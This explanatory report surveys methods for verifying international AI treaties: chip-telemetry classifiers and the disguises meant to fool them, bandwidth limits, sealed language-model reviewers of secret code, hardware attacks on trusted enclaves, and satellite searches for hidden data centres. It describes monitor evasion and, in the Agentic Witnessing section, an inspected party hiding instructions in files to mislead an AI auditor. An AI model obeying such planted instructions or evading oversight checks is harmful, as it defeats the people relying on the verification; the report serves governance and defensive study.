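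Rahman and Tajdari tested whether telemetry can show that a chip is training a model, which is the question a treaty would raise. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. On telemetry windows from runs held out of its training data, their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 11 of every 1,000 training windows and wrongly flagged about 31 of every 1,000 others. Accuracy was almost as high with five-second windows. A classifier trained on eight of the chip types also scored at least 99% on the ninth, so inspectors may not need labelled recordings from every type of chip. Training on a single type worked less well, and classifiers trained only on a consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

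Gargiulo and Kulp used only the current in the power cable, sampled about ten million times a second for five seconds. They made 930 recordings of 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and of 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Always answering "training" would have been 55% accurate. A score that weights the three classes equally was slightly lower, at 0.955 out of 1, which suggests that the classifier was less accurate on the two smaller classes. Sampling 256 times more slowly still gave about 95% accuracy, which should make such a monitor much cheaper to run.

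The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts. In normal use a model also writes an answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic. This could make inference easier to recognise, but a chip that switches between reading and writing might also produce dips like those of an optimizer update.

| Study | Readings | Question | Accuracy | Detection of disguises missing from the training data |
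|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Seven chip sensors, 60 seconds | Which of 26 networks is the chip training? | 93% at best | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip counters, 30 seconds | Is the chip training? | 98.2%, with disguised runs included | 43% to 100%, depending on the disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power-cable current, 5 seconds | Training, inference or non-AI? | 97% on undisguised work | At least 99% for three disguises, 48% to 88% for the fourth |

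### Operators who disguise training

Scher and Thiergart doubt such classifiers because training could be disguised with little loss of performance. A state might, for instance, accept training that runs 20% slower to make it look like inference. Both 2026 studies tested this by disguising training workloads and running their own detectors on them.

Rahman and Tajdari produced 20 families of disguise for training workloads over five rounds of alternating attack and defence. Some varied the load on the chip, some imitated other software, and some mixed a little training into a lot of inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads was unreliable, catching none of the training under one disguise and nearly all of it under others. Once the researchers added examples of a disguise to the training data, the classifier caught that disguise every time. A real evader would try something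 new, so the more informative test leaves one family out of the training data and measures how often the classifier catches it. Detection in this test averaged 95.2% across families whose designers had not studied the classifier, and 92.2% when families whose designers had studied it were included.

Rahman and Tajdari's lowest detection rate, 42.6%, was for a case that used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA updates leave little trace when they are spread thinly through inference. Training across several chips was much easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the chips must keep exchanging results.

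Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and found the same weak spot. Their detector, trained on the other disguises, caught at least 99% of three of them and between 48% and 88% of the recordings with thinly spread LoRA. The update filled only about 1% of each recording, so it barely changed features calculated over the whole five seconds. They added a rule that looks for the update directly, by measuring the depth of the deepest dip:

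dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current)

A level trace gives a value near 0, and the disguised recordings typically gave about 0.68. The rule also requires most of the signal during the dip to lie at low frequencies, which rules out an idle chip. With this addition, detection rose to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule to catch this disguise, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against a different one. The rule also adds some false alarms on recordings that they did not use to set its threshold.

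In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising a workload cut the rate of training by between 28% and 69%, and the disguise that worked best was usually among the slowest. The reference run, which takes a month on 100,000 H100s, would then take between six weeks and three months. Rahman and Tajdari consider such trade-offs unviable at frontier scale. That may be true for a company paying for its chips by the hour, but a government that badly wanted the model might well wait three months. It is more reassuring that hardened detectors caught nearly all the disguises suited to building a new model. LoRA changes too little of a model to be a good way of building a new one, so the detectors' weakness against it matters more for rules against modifying existing models.

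The evaders in these studies were also much less capable than a state would be. The same researchers wrote the disguises and the classifiers, and Rahman and Tajdari's disguises used a standard programming framework, without custom low-level code for the chip. But a verifying party could combine several instruments. Rahman and Tajdari measured one desktop computer's power use at the wall socket and found that some disguises made its main processor work hard. The parts of the computer other than the AI chip then drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, a difference that the chip's own counters did not register.

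When neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted, the verifying party may have to accept less specific evidence. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements of timing and memory behaviour that don't rely on the chip's firmware or counters. These measurements indicate whether a chip is really computing, which is useful to know, but they don't classify the job.

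### Work that does not fit the labels

The reference rule allows training below 10^26 operations, so the label "training" alone does not indicate a violation. Companies routinely fine-tune finished models on small sets of specialised data, which uses the same forward pass, backward pass and update as a frontier training run. All of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings were of existing models being trained further. One chip's power trace doesn't show how many other chips are working on the same model or for how long, so the verifying party also needs evidence about the size of the job. Some of this can come from the operator's declarations and the traffic between chips.

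Reinforcement learning, which also defeats the data-commitment scheme of Choi and colleagues, is harder to classify. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and an update strengthens whatever worked. The attempts are ordinary inference and can run on different chips from the updates. If they do, a classifier would correctly label those chips "inference", even though their work is part of training. If a developer used 10^26 operations this way, with 90% going to attempts, the classifier would count only 10^25 operations as training, a tenth of the threshold.

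A treaty would have to state whether the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning count as training. If they do, the verifying party needs some way to link the inference chips to the model updates, because answers written for customers and answers written for training can produce the same power trace. Neither of the 2026 studies included reinforcement learning. The closest evidence is Rahman and Tajdari's test of training mixed with two to twenty times as much inference, a disguise unfamiliar to the classifier, which detected it 87% of the time on average. Detection could be harder in large projects than that figure suggests, because they run inference and updates on separate chips.

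Scientific computing has been easier to classify, at least on a small scale. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling at the level of a whole facility, and found no published false alarm rate for attempts to do so. The chip-level studies are more encouraging. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 runs of scientific software, such as simulations of many bodies attracting one another, and Gargiulo and Kulp included basic routines such as sorting and Fourier transforms. Training that imitated Fourier transforms or cryptocurrency mining evaded the classifier trained on undisguised workloads at least about three-quarters of the time, but the hardened classifier caught 99% of it. Large simulations spread over thousands of chips remain untested. They could cause false alarms, since a classifier with three labels will assign one of them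 even to a program unlike anything in its training data.

A training run spread over several sites remains difficult to catch. Each chip still performs backward passes and updates, so a classifier at each site could correctly label the work as training while each operator still appeared to be under the threshold. The verifying party would have to add up the chip-hours across sites and show that they belong to one model. Ansari also reports that classification gets less accurate when training is spread across providers. The several-chip tests above do not settle this, because they ran on single machines with at most eight chips, where the heavy traffic that reveals training is strongest.

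### Making the classes easier to separate

Inspectors could use temporary code access, which Scher and Thiergart favour, instead of improving the classifier. An inspector would review the code once, confirm that the chips are running inference on a particular model, and record their power draw as a baseline. Later checks would only need to confirm that the power draw still matches. Without code access, inspectors would have to predict the power draw from the operator's description of the job and the hardware, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

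Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between groups of chips. Their example is Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. Each group processed its own share of the data, and after every step of about 6.2 seconds the groups had to combine their gradients, which are used to update the weights. At two bytes per weight, each group had to send and receive about 812 gigabytes per step, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, a group of 128 chips only has to receive and send tokens, which takes at most about 85 kilobytes a second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

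A limit set within that gap would let each group serve customers but prevent the groups from training a model together. Inspectors could impose it with slower network equipment and check it with visits and cameras, without access to any code. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible within two years.

Distributed training narrows the gap because groups of chips can train separately for a hundred steps before combining their results, and can compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart multiply these savings together and assume that training might need 10,000 times less bandwidth, about 13 megabytes a second. They therefore propose a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would still slow such a run about a hundredfold. They acknowledge that their bandwidth estimate is rough. The experiments on infrequent exchange used models of at most about 7 billion weights, and the compression result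 comes from fine-tuning. An operator could also split a model by layers, so that each group passes on intermediate results rather than gradients, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that this would be far too slow for a frontier model under the same limit.

How much the limit achieves depends on the treaty's threshold. At 40% of peak speed, a single group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years for the reference run, so preventing groups from working together effectively blocks it. Under the cap of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty, the same group could finish a forbidden run in under eight months, so the limit would need to be combined with smaller groups or an additional check. The limit also does little about reinforcement learning, because the attempts need hardly more bandwidth than customer traffic. Scher and Thiergart raise the same problem for models that learn from large amounts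 of AI-written data, where inference could take up most of the compute.

The limit would burden legitimate users. Loading Llama 3.1 into a group's memory would take about 75 days at the permitted rate, so the equipment would have to allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would need to control what is sent during these transfers. Services that handle images or video might exceed the limit. The limit could also affect text services if the most efficient way to run a future model required more than 128 chips. Under the reference rule, operators would need separate, unrestricted clusters for the training they declare.

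Limits on numerical precision rest on a similar idea. Storing numbers in fewer bits saves time and memory but causes more rounding. Training has traditionally needed more precision than inference, because rounding can wipe out the tiny changes made to each weight, so a chip restricted to low precision would be better at running models than at training them. Scher and Thiergart mention precision only as a possible signal for a classifier, and they suspect that a state could spoof many such signals. The difference in precision between training and inference is also shrinking. MIRI's draft treaty estimates the cost of training runs assuming they use 8-bit numbers, which are also common for inference. A limit low enough to hamper training would probably reduce the quality of some models' answers, and it would make the chips useless for much scientific work, which often needs 64 bits. Scher and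 Thiergart hope for future chips that run models efficiently but train them very inefficiently, but not all of today's inference chips are that limited.

### Rules that leave no trace in telemetry

Some proposed rules restrict how developers do AI research, regardless of how much compute they use. A treaty might ban experiments with new training algorithms, limit the share of AI-written text in training data, or forbid the use of existing models to do AI research. Scher doubts that inspectors could enforce most realistic versions of such rules by classifying chip activity. Training with a forbidden algorithm involves the same kinds of computation as training with a permitted one, and changing the source of the training text need not change the power draw. Inference used for AI research also looks like inference used for other tasks.

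The experiments can also be very small. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Even perfect monitoring of large data centres could miss work on that scale. Rahman and Tajdari's readings don't reveal the content of a workload, which they present as a strength because it protects the inspected party's secrets. But verifying compliance with a rule about research methods requires that content, so a person or a machine has to read the code, the training data or the model's conversations.

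## AI reviewers that read secret code, data and model traffic

Several researchers have designed versions of the sealed reviewer introduced earlier, a language model that reads the inspected party's code, training data or model traffic and releases only a short verdict.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes the traditional approach of using human inspectors. Its inspection agency must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", but the inspectors would still see those secrets. The rule will not reassure a government that expects its rival to recruit inspectors as spies.

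### Four review tasks

Four of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue depend on AI reviewers of this kind. In one, an AI system would screen all the production and research code of organisations that have declared themselves under the agreement, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. It would report only findings that matter for compliance, for example that a program implements a new training algorithm. Software companies already use AI tools to review code, mostly for bugs and security holes, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them for this purpose.

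Inspectors could also check training runs on monitored clusters for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. Scher describes a state that does its research in a secret data centre too small to find, then needs a large cluster, which inspectors probably know about, to train a strong model with the results. If every training job on the monitored clusters must come with its code, a reviewer can check that each algorithm is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Scher considers this check especially valuable, although it cannot stop a state whose secret sites are also big enough for the training. The two sides would also need to agree on a record of known methods. Companies keep many of their methods unpublished, so the record would contain many secrets and would have to stay inside the sealed machine.

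For training data, a rule might limit the share of AI-written text, specify which models may generate it, or restrict the subjects it covers. Scher also mentions a 5% cap on computer code, which would keep models from becoming good at AI research. The reviewer would sort the data into permitted and forbidden kinds and report whether the mix is within the limits. This only helps if the model was trained on the data under review. The tests by Choi and colleagues address that problem, but Scher does not consider them ready for use. He also expects negotiators to struggle to define which changes to the data count as a forbidden improvement.

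Inference review checks whether anyone is using a capable model for forbidden research. It covers everything that passes through the running model, including users' prompts, the model's answers and its use of software tools. AI companies already screen their traffic for prohibited uses, so Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers all the traffic would be much harder. Running a model also takes few chips, so a state could do the forbidden work on a small cluster that nobody monitors.

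Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, which would make inference review more important. He also notes that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people intensively. That is probably right for AI agents working inside a laboratory, but a commercial model's traffic includes its customers' conversations.

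### An agreed model in place of a trusted person

The idea comes from a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they have. Each could tell a trusted friend the amount, and the friend would announce only who is richer. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable AI model could take the friend's place, and calls this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

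The parties first agree on the model, the exact prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. For the millionaires, the model might be Google's open model Gemma, with a prompt that asks which of two numbers is bigger, two 32-bit integers as inputs, and "first" and "second" as the permitted outputs. In another of the paper's examples, which is closer to treaty inspection, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data carelessly, but the business does not want to show its code. They agree on a model and a prompt, the model reads the code, and the system can output only "YES" or "NO". If the answer is "YES", the system notifies both of them.

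The environment needs three properties to work. The model must be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next. Information must flow in and out only along routes the parties have fixed in advance, and each party must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in use. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues say that all three are only partly achievable today.

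An imaginary machine illustrates the ideal. The model would be built into the hardware of its chip, which the parties would X-ray and compare with the blueprints. Its memory would lose its contents without power, so switching the machine off and on would reset it. The machine would sit inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and its only possible output would be a number from 1 to 10.

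Cryptographers already have tools for such problems. Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private inputs without learning each other's inputs. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. Both tools can be proved secure from mathematical assumptions and are better than an AI model for small, well-defined tasks. They become impractical for large calculations because the computing they require grows with the number of elementary steps.

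Language models run very slowly under multi-party computation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token with a model of 7 billion weights. At that speed, a reviewer that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning would need about five weeks. The paper puts the slowdown from running a model in a trusted execution environment at under 7%.

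A deeper problem is that many treaty questions have no exact mathematical form. A cryptographer can prove that a program adds two numbers correctly because addition has a precise definition, but nobody has an equally precise definition of "a novel training method" or "a test harness".

Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are heuristic, and therefore weaker than cryptographic ones. Correct answers depend on the model's ability, which the parties can test but not prove. Privacy depends on whether the machine enforces the limits. They think some of this uncertainty is unavoidable because human language is imprecise.

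They also ran a small experiment to test how well a model checks precise claims. They gave Gemini-1.5-Flash 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 coloured points and asked whether any two linked points shared a colour. The model was right only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring, it was correct in 83% of cases, but it recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. Newer models would probably do much better, but this one wrote a correct checking program more often than it gave a correct answer itself. This suggests that, under the reference rule, ordinary software should add up a run's operations and the language model should handle questions that require reading and judgement.

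### The sealed machine and its known weaknesses

Today's closest equivalent to the imaginary machine is a trusted execution environment, which encrypts the memory that the protected program uses. It proves which program is running through remote attestation. An outsider sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the processor signs it together with a hash of the program:

signature = Sign(Hash(program), nonce)

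The processor makes the signature with a secret key stored in its hardware. The outsider checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with the agreed program's hash. The nonce stops the operator from reusing an old signature.

Remote attestation therefore depends on the secret key and on the company responsible for it. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), Intel's system signs reports with a global key that Intel manages, and checking a report requires contacting Intel's servers. AMD gives each processor its own key during manufacture. In either case, China would have to trust a signature that depends on an American company.

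Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP, its system for protecting virtual machines. Anyone with that secret could presumably sign a report for a reviewer that never ran.

Other attacks need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both published in 2026, which insert a device between the processor and its memory. It also cites BadRAM, which makes two addresses point to the same memory location so that an attacker can reach protected data through the second address. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites WireTap, a similar attack on the memory connection of Intel servers. It also cites TDXdown, which advances a protected program one instruction at a time and counts the steps.

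These attacks matter more between states than in a commercial cloud, because each side has a reason to attack any machine it holds. The inspected party could try to forge a verdict of compliance if it hosts the reviewer, and the verifying party could try to read the secret code if it does. Designers of nuclear information barriers faced the same problem. The safest place for the reviewer is probably a guarded neutral building, like the one needed for recomputation.

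Large models add a difficulty because they run on AI chips rather than ordinary processors. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the protected modes of ordinary processors keep data in memory confidential, but those of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 do not, and they also do not guarantee that the chip retains nothing. They say operators therefore have to isolate the equipment and switch the power off between uses.

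Even if its security holds, a trusted computer can prove only which program ran on which input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather report: the computer can prove that it fetched the report from a particular website, but not that it is raining. A sealed AI reviewer likewise cannot prove that the records it reads are accurate, so the verifying party still needs commitments and recomputation.

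### An auditor with four possible answers

Rowstron (2026), of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, turns the idea into a detailed protocol in *Agentic Witnessing*. His running example is a scientist who wants credit for a paper without publishing the code behind it. The protocol uses three software agents. One belongs to the inspected party and controls access to its files. Another belongs to the verifying party and decides what to ask. The third is an auditor that sits between them, a language-model agent running in a trusted execution environment, and both sides can inspect its published code.

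An audit starts when the inspected party's agent issues a signed ticket. The ticket sets limits, for example 40 questions from the verifying party and 50 file or search requests by the auditor for each question. The auditor starts up and proves through remote attestation that it is running the published program under that ticket. The inspected party's agent then hashes every file in the collection and signs a hash of the whole list. If a file later differs from its listed hash, the audit stops, so the inspected party cannot change its code in response to the questions.

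The verifying party's agent, which also uses a language model, breaks a broad question into small ones and chooses each based on earlier answers. To answer each one, the auditor can list, read or search files, but only through the inspected party's agent. It then returns "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A simple filter blocks any other output, and the verifying party receives no explanation of the answer.

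A chain of hashes ties each answer to what the auditor read:

H₀ = Hash(file list, ticket)

Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, requestᵢ, replyᵢ)

Each link contains the previous one, so nobody can change, remove or reorder an exchange without changing every later link. Both agents sign the chain as it grows, and the inspected party countersigns each verdict. Rowstron used two formal verification tools to prove, among other things, that an attacker who controls the network cannot obtain the files and that the inspected party cannot later deny what it showed. The proofs assume that the hardware is secure, and they do not cover the quality of the language model's judgement.

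The auditor also writes a full record of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the inspected party can read it. Rowstron relies on this record for the hardest case, in which the inspected party hides instructions in its files to mislead the auditor. The attempt may succeed, but it leaves signed evidence that a court could demand. Rival states rarely share a court with that power, so a treaty would need its own rule for opening the record, perhaps with a neutral party holding part of the key.

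### What the 80-bit limit covers

Rowstron limits what the verifying party can learn by counting possible answers. An answer with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. For K questions the limit is

leakage ≤ K × log₂ 4 = 2K bits

An audit of 40 questions with four possible answers each can reveal at most 80 bits, because there are only 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, different sequences of answers. This limit holds however the verifying party words its questions, as long as only the answers get out.

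A single audit can leak at most 80 bits, which is far too little to steal a model. Copying a one-terabyte file of weights, which contains 8 × 10¹² bits, would take at least 100 billion audits. But four audits of 40 questions could extract a 256-bit encryption key if the auditor answered whatever it was asked. Because the 80-bit limit applies to each audit separately, the inspected party also has to restrict how often audits take place. Weekly audits could leak at most 4,160 bits a year, or about 520 characters of plain text.

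The limit restricts the amount of information but not its value, and many useful secrets are short. With 17 yes-or-no questions, a verifying party could learn exactly how many chips a run used, for any number up to 131,072. One answer could confirm that a laboratory has adopted a technique its rival was unsure about. Rowstron suggests that the inspected party could approve each question in advance. That would block questions unrelated to compliance, but it would also show the inspected party what its rival suspects.

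Even without advance approval, information also flows from the inspector to the inspected party. The inspected party's agent sees every file the auditor requests, and the encrypted record it can open at the end contains all the questions. An inspector who acted on a tip from a source inside the laboratory might expose that source.

Information can also leak by routes other than the four answers. If an auditor takes longer over complicated code, its response time reveals something about the code. Rowstron suggests a fixed response time, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement it. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours. The verifying party also receives a copy of the encrypted record, which includes the full exchange with the inspected party's files. It cannot read the copy, but it could keep it and try to steal the key later. A treaty could avoid this risk by requiring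 the copy to be sent to a neutral body instead.

### The test on 21 published codebases

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer-science papers whose code is public, treating the code as secret. The auditor used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a strong commercial model. The verifying party's agent had five broad questions about each codebase: whether it implements what the paper describes, whether there is good evidence that it produced the published results, whether it is complete and tested, whether it is of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography is correct.

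Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 small questions. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions, so a strict 80-bit limit would have cut them short. The audit with the most questions would have needed 108 bits.

The auditor found that 18 codebases implemented their papers, two did so partly and one did not. Rowstron inspected the unexpected answers and thought they looked correct. In one of the partial cases, the code lacked the operating system changes that the paper's method needs. When Rowstron audited a draft of his own paper, the auditor noticed that the text described question limits that he had not yet programmed. This is encouraging because a treaty reviewer would also have to notice when code differs from its description.

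As a negative control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a paper chosen at random from the other 20. The answers to both questions about the match should have been "no", and they were in all 42 cases. But a paper on a different subject is much easier to reject than the almost accurate description of the right code that a cheating state would supply.

The other three questions did not depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same when the paper changed, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which is correct only if the total includes the two questions whose answers were supposed to change. He thinks most of the changed answers were borderline. A verifying party could ask each question several times, but the repeats would use up its allowance.

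Rowstron also gave the code, the papers and the auditor's verdicts to Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, and had it answer the questions before comparing its answers with the auditor's. It disagreed with 11 of the auditor's 105 answers, all on the three questions that did not concern the paper. Some of these answers look like false alarms. For example, the auditor claimed that one project used insecure home-made cryptography, but the assistant found no evidence of this. Another looks like a missed violation. The auditor reported that a project called StreamBox was complete and tested, but the assistant found that its source files were empty skeletons. The auditor had already found that StreamBox's code did not implement its paper, but it could not use that finding because it keeps nothing from one question to the next. This statelessness protects secrets, but it seems to have made the auditor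 less accurate here.

None of these figures is a true error rate. The assistant relied on the same model as the auditor, so both may have made the same mistakes, and Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

The prototype was less private than the design. Rowstron's computer had no trusted execution environment, so he simulated one. The model ran on an outside company's servers, which received the parts of the code that the auditor read. He calls this a significant compromise, which he made because the strongest models give better results. It might suit a business that already has a confidentiality agreement with the provider, but no state would send secret training code to a company in a rival country. The alternative, which Rowstron did not test, is to run a smaller open model, such as Llama-8B, entirely inside the protected machine.

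### Letting the reviewer write sentences

Duddu and He's Trusted Model Environment, published in September 2026, did run its models in protected hardware, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. It also allowed free-text answers, which could give an inspector much more information than "true" or "false" but make leaks harder to prevent. It has three applications. In one, outsiders ask questions about a private document. In another, several parties learn which categories their private lists have in common, but not the entries. In the third, users query a private database without revealing which records hold the answers.

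The system has two defences against leaks. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity in ways that push it to reveal secrets, and then trains it to withhold them anyway. A second model then checks each answer and rewrites any that still reveals a secret.

Without these defences, the three models tested revealed marked secrets word for word in 49% to 100% of answers to hostile questions, depending on the model and application. With both defences, the average rate was at most 4%, and at most 5% for questions that sought secrets indirectly by asking for descriptions or spellings.

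A risk of a few per cent per question adds up over a long inspection. If each of 40 hostile questions had a 3% chance of revealing a secret, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 70%. Duddu and He acknowledge that their figures are a lower bound, because the tests counted only secrets that an automatic tool had marked, such as names, places, dates and telephone numbers. Secrets in training code, such as an unusual way of scheduling updates, are very different from these. For treaty work, Rowstron's four answers seem safer.

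The defences had a modest effect on accuracy. On general knowledge and common-sense tests, the models scored between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points lower. On the applications themselves, which were scored from 0 to 1, the average fell by no more than 0.033 in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In the ninth, one model's score for finding shared categories fell from 0.778 to 0.638.

The defences also take time. For questions about a document, a model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer, checking added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting, when necessary, added another 29.4 seconds. Attestation, in which the system signs a statement that ties each answer to the exact model, prompt and input, added at most 0.18% to the running time. These signed statements are useful for verification because both sides could later prove which model gave a disputed answer.

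Hiding which records the reviewer reads added much more overhead. The system scans the entire database in a fixed order for every batch of questions, so an observer learns nothing from the pattern of access. This reduced an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%. The overhead over ordinary retrieval rose from 233% with 10 records to 2,567% with 80, and Duddu and He consider the method infeasible for more than 100,000 records. In a treaty inspection, this protection would keep the inspected party from inferring an inspector's suspicions from the files the reviewer opens, but a large laboratory's code and logs would probably be too big for a full scan.

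| Design | Permitted answers | Protected hardware in the tests | Model in the tests | Material in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Capable Model Environment (Shumailov and colleagues) | Whatever the parties agree | None | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 1,000 small colouring puzzles |
| Agentic Witnessing (Rowstron) | Four | Simulated | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on outside servers | 21 public codebases of 3 to 26 megabytes |
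| Trusted Model Environment (Duddu and He) | Free text, checked before release | Intel processor and NVIDIA H100 | Open models of 7 to 9 billion weights | Public question-and-answer and encyclopaedia texts |

None of the three projects tested a reviewer on the training code of a frontier model or against an opponent with a state's resources. The strongest model in the table had the weakest privacy, and the system with real protected hardware used small models. Duddu and He chose small models so that the main model and the one that checks and rewrites its answers would fit on a single H100. They expect the design to work with larger models spread over several chips, but have not shown this. They also excluded attacks on the protected hardware.

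### Questions an inspector might ask under the reference rule

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s. Its log lists a training job of 6 × 10²⁵ operations in March and another of 7 × 10²⁵ in May. Each is below the reference limit of 10²⁶, so the state has not let its rival monitor either one. If the May job continued training the March model, the two jobs total 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the state has broken a rule that counts continued training as one run.

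Ordinary software could do the first part of the inspection. It would recalculate the number of operations in each job from the number of weights and tokens, and check that the code given to the AI reviewer matches the fingerprints the operator committed to when the jobs began. The AI reviewer would then answer questions that depend on what the code does.

| Question for the reviewer | What "true" might mean | An innocent explanation |
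|---|---|---|
| Did the May job start from weights that another job produced? | One large run split in two | A brief fine-tuning of a finished model |
| Does any program logged as inference or testing change a model's weights? | Hidden training | A test that trains a tiny model to check the software |
| Does any training job use answers generated on chips logged as inference? | Reinforcement learning that the log counts only in part | A small amount of AI-written practice material |
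| Can the site's software start a job without creating a log entry? | Jobs missing from the record | A tool for engineers who are fixing faults |

Workload classifiers struggle with the reinforcement learning in the third question, but the code shows where the generated answers go.

Every "true" in the table has an innocent explanation, so the verifying party would need to ask follow-up questions. In Rowstron's tests, answering each broad question took about eight small ones on average. Four broad questions would therefore take about 30 small ones, which is within his allowance of 40, and would leak at most about 60 bits. A monthly audit of this kind would release at most about 730 bits a year for one site. This limit would protect the weights, but an inspected party would still want to approve the wording of the questions.

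The two sides would also have to decide in advance how to treat an "unsure" verdict. Counting it as a pass would let an operator escape scrutiny by writing code that is hard to follow, while counting it as an alarm would expose honest laboratories to accusations, because they have plenty of untidy code. One compromise is to recompute the job in question whenever the reviewer is unsure. The operator would lose some time, but the "unsure" verdict would not count as evidence of a violation.

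## Searching for undeclared data centres

Classifiers, sealed reviewers and recomputation all require the verifying party to know where the chips are. To find undeclared sites, it has to rely mostly on national technical means, the imagery and intelligence it can collect without the inspected party's help. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) distinguishes these from methods that need the suspected state's approval and methods that depend on rules about hardware. Nuclear arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have protected this kind of collection for decades. According to Scher, the treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly authorise it and forbid each side to interfere with the other's monitoring.

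*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that states locate existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, public information, electricity monitoring, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers. AI could help with most of these because they produce more material than analysts can read. However, there is little measured evidence of how well AI does this, and nearly all of it comes from sites whose owners were not trying to hide them.

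### Satellite images

A large AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it must remove a great deal of heat and needs uninterrupted power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together identify one: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that analysts can identify these features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less.

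An automated search would probably work in two stages. Software would first compare old and new images of a whole region and flag large areas of freshly cleared land or new buildings. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with ten-metre pixels, are good enough for that. A classifier would then look for cooling units, generators and substations in sharper images of the flagged places. Starting with the free images saves money, because sharp commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $144 million. A major power has its own satellites, but it would still have to sort through the images.

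The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual at present". Developers would need many labelled images, and the features of data centres vary between countries and companies. For example, substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors, and one standard Amazon design has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation also considers ordinary satellite images much better for following the construction of a known data centre than for finding one whose location is unknown, a task to which they are poorly suited.

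Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt detection limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

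The classifier's rate of false alarms is not given, and it matters a great deal in a search. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, of which ten are hidden data centres, and the software finds all ten but also flags 1% of the others. Analysts would then have about 1,010 places to examine, and only about one in a hundred would be a data centre. An intelligence agency could manage that, but it would have to treat the software's output as a list of leads to check.

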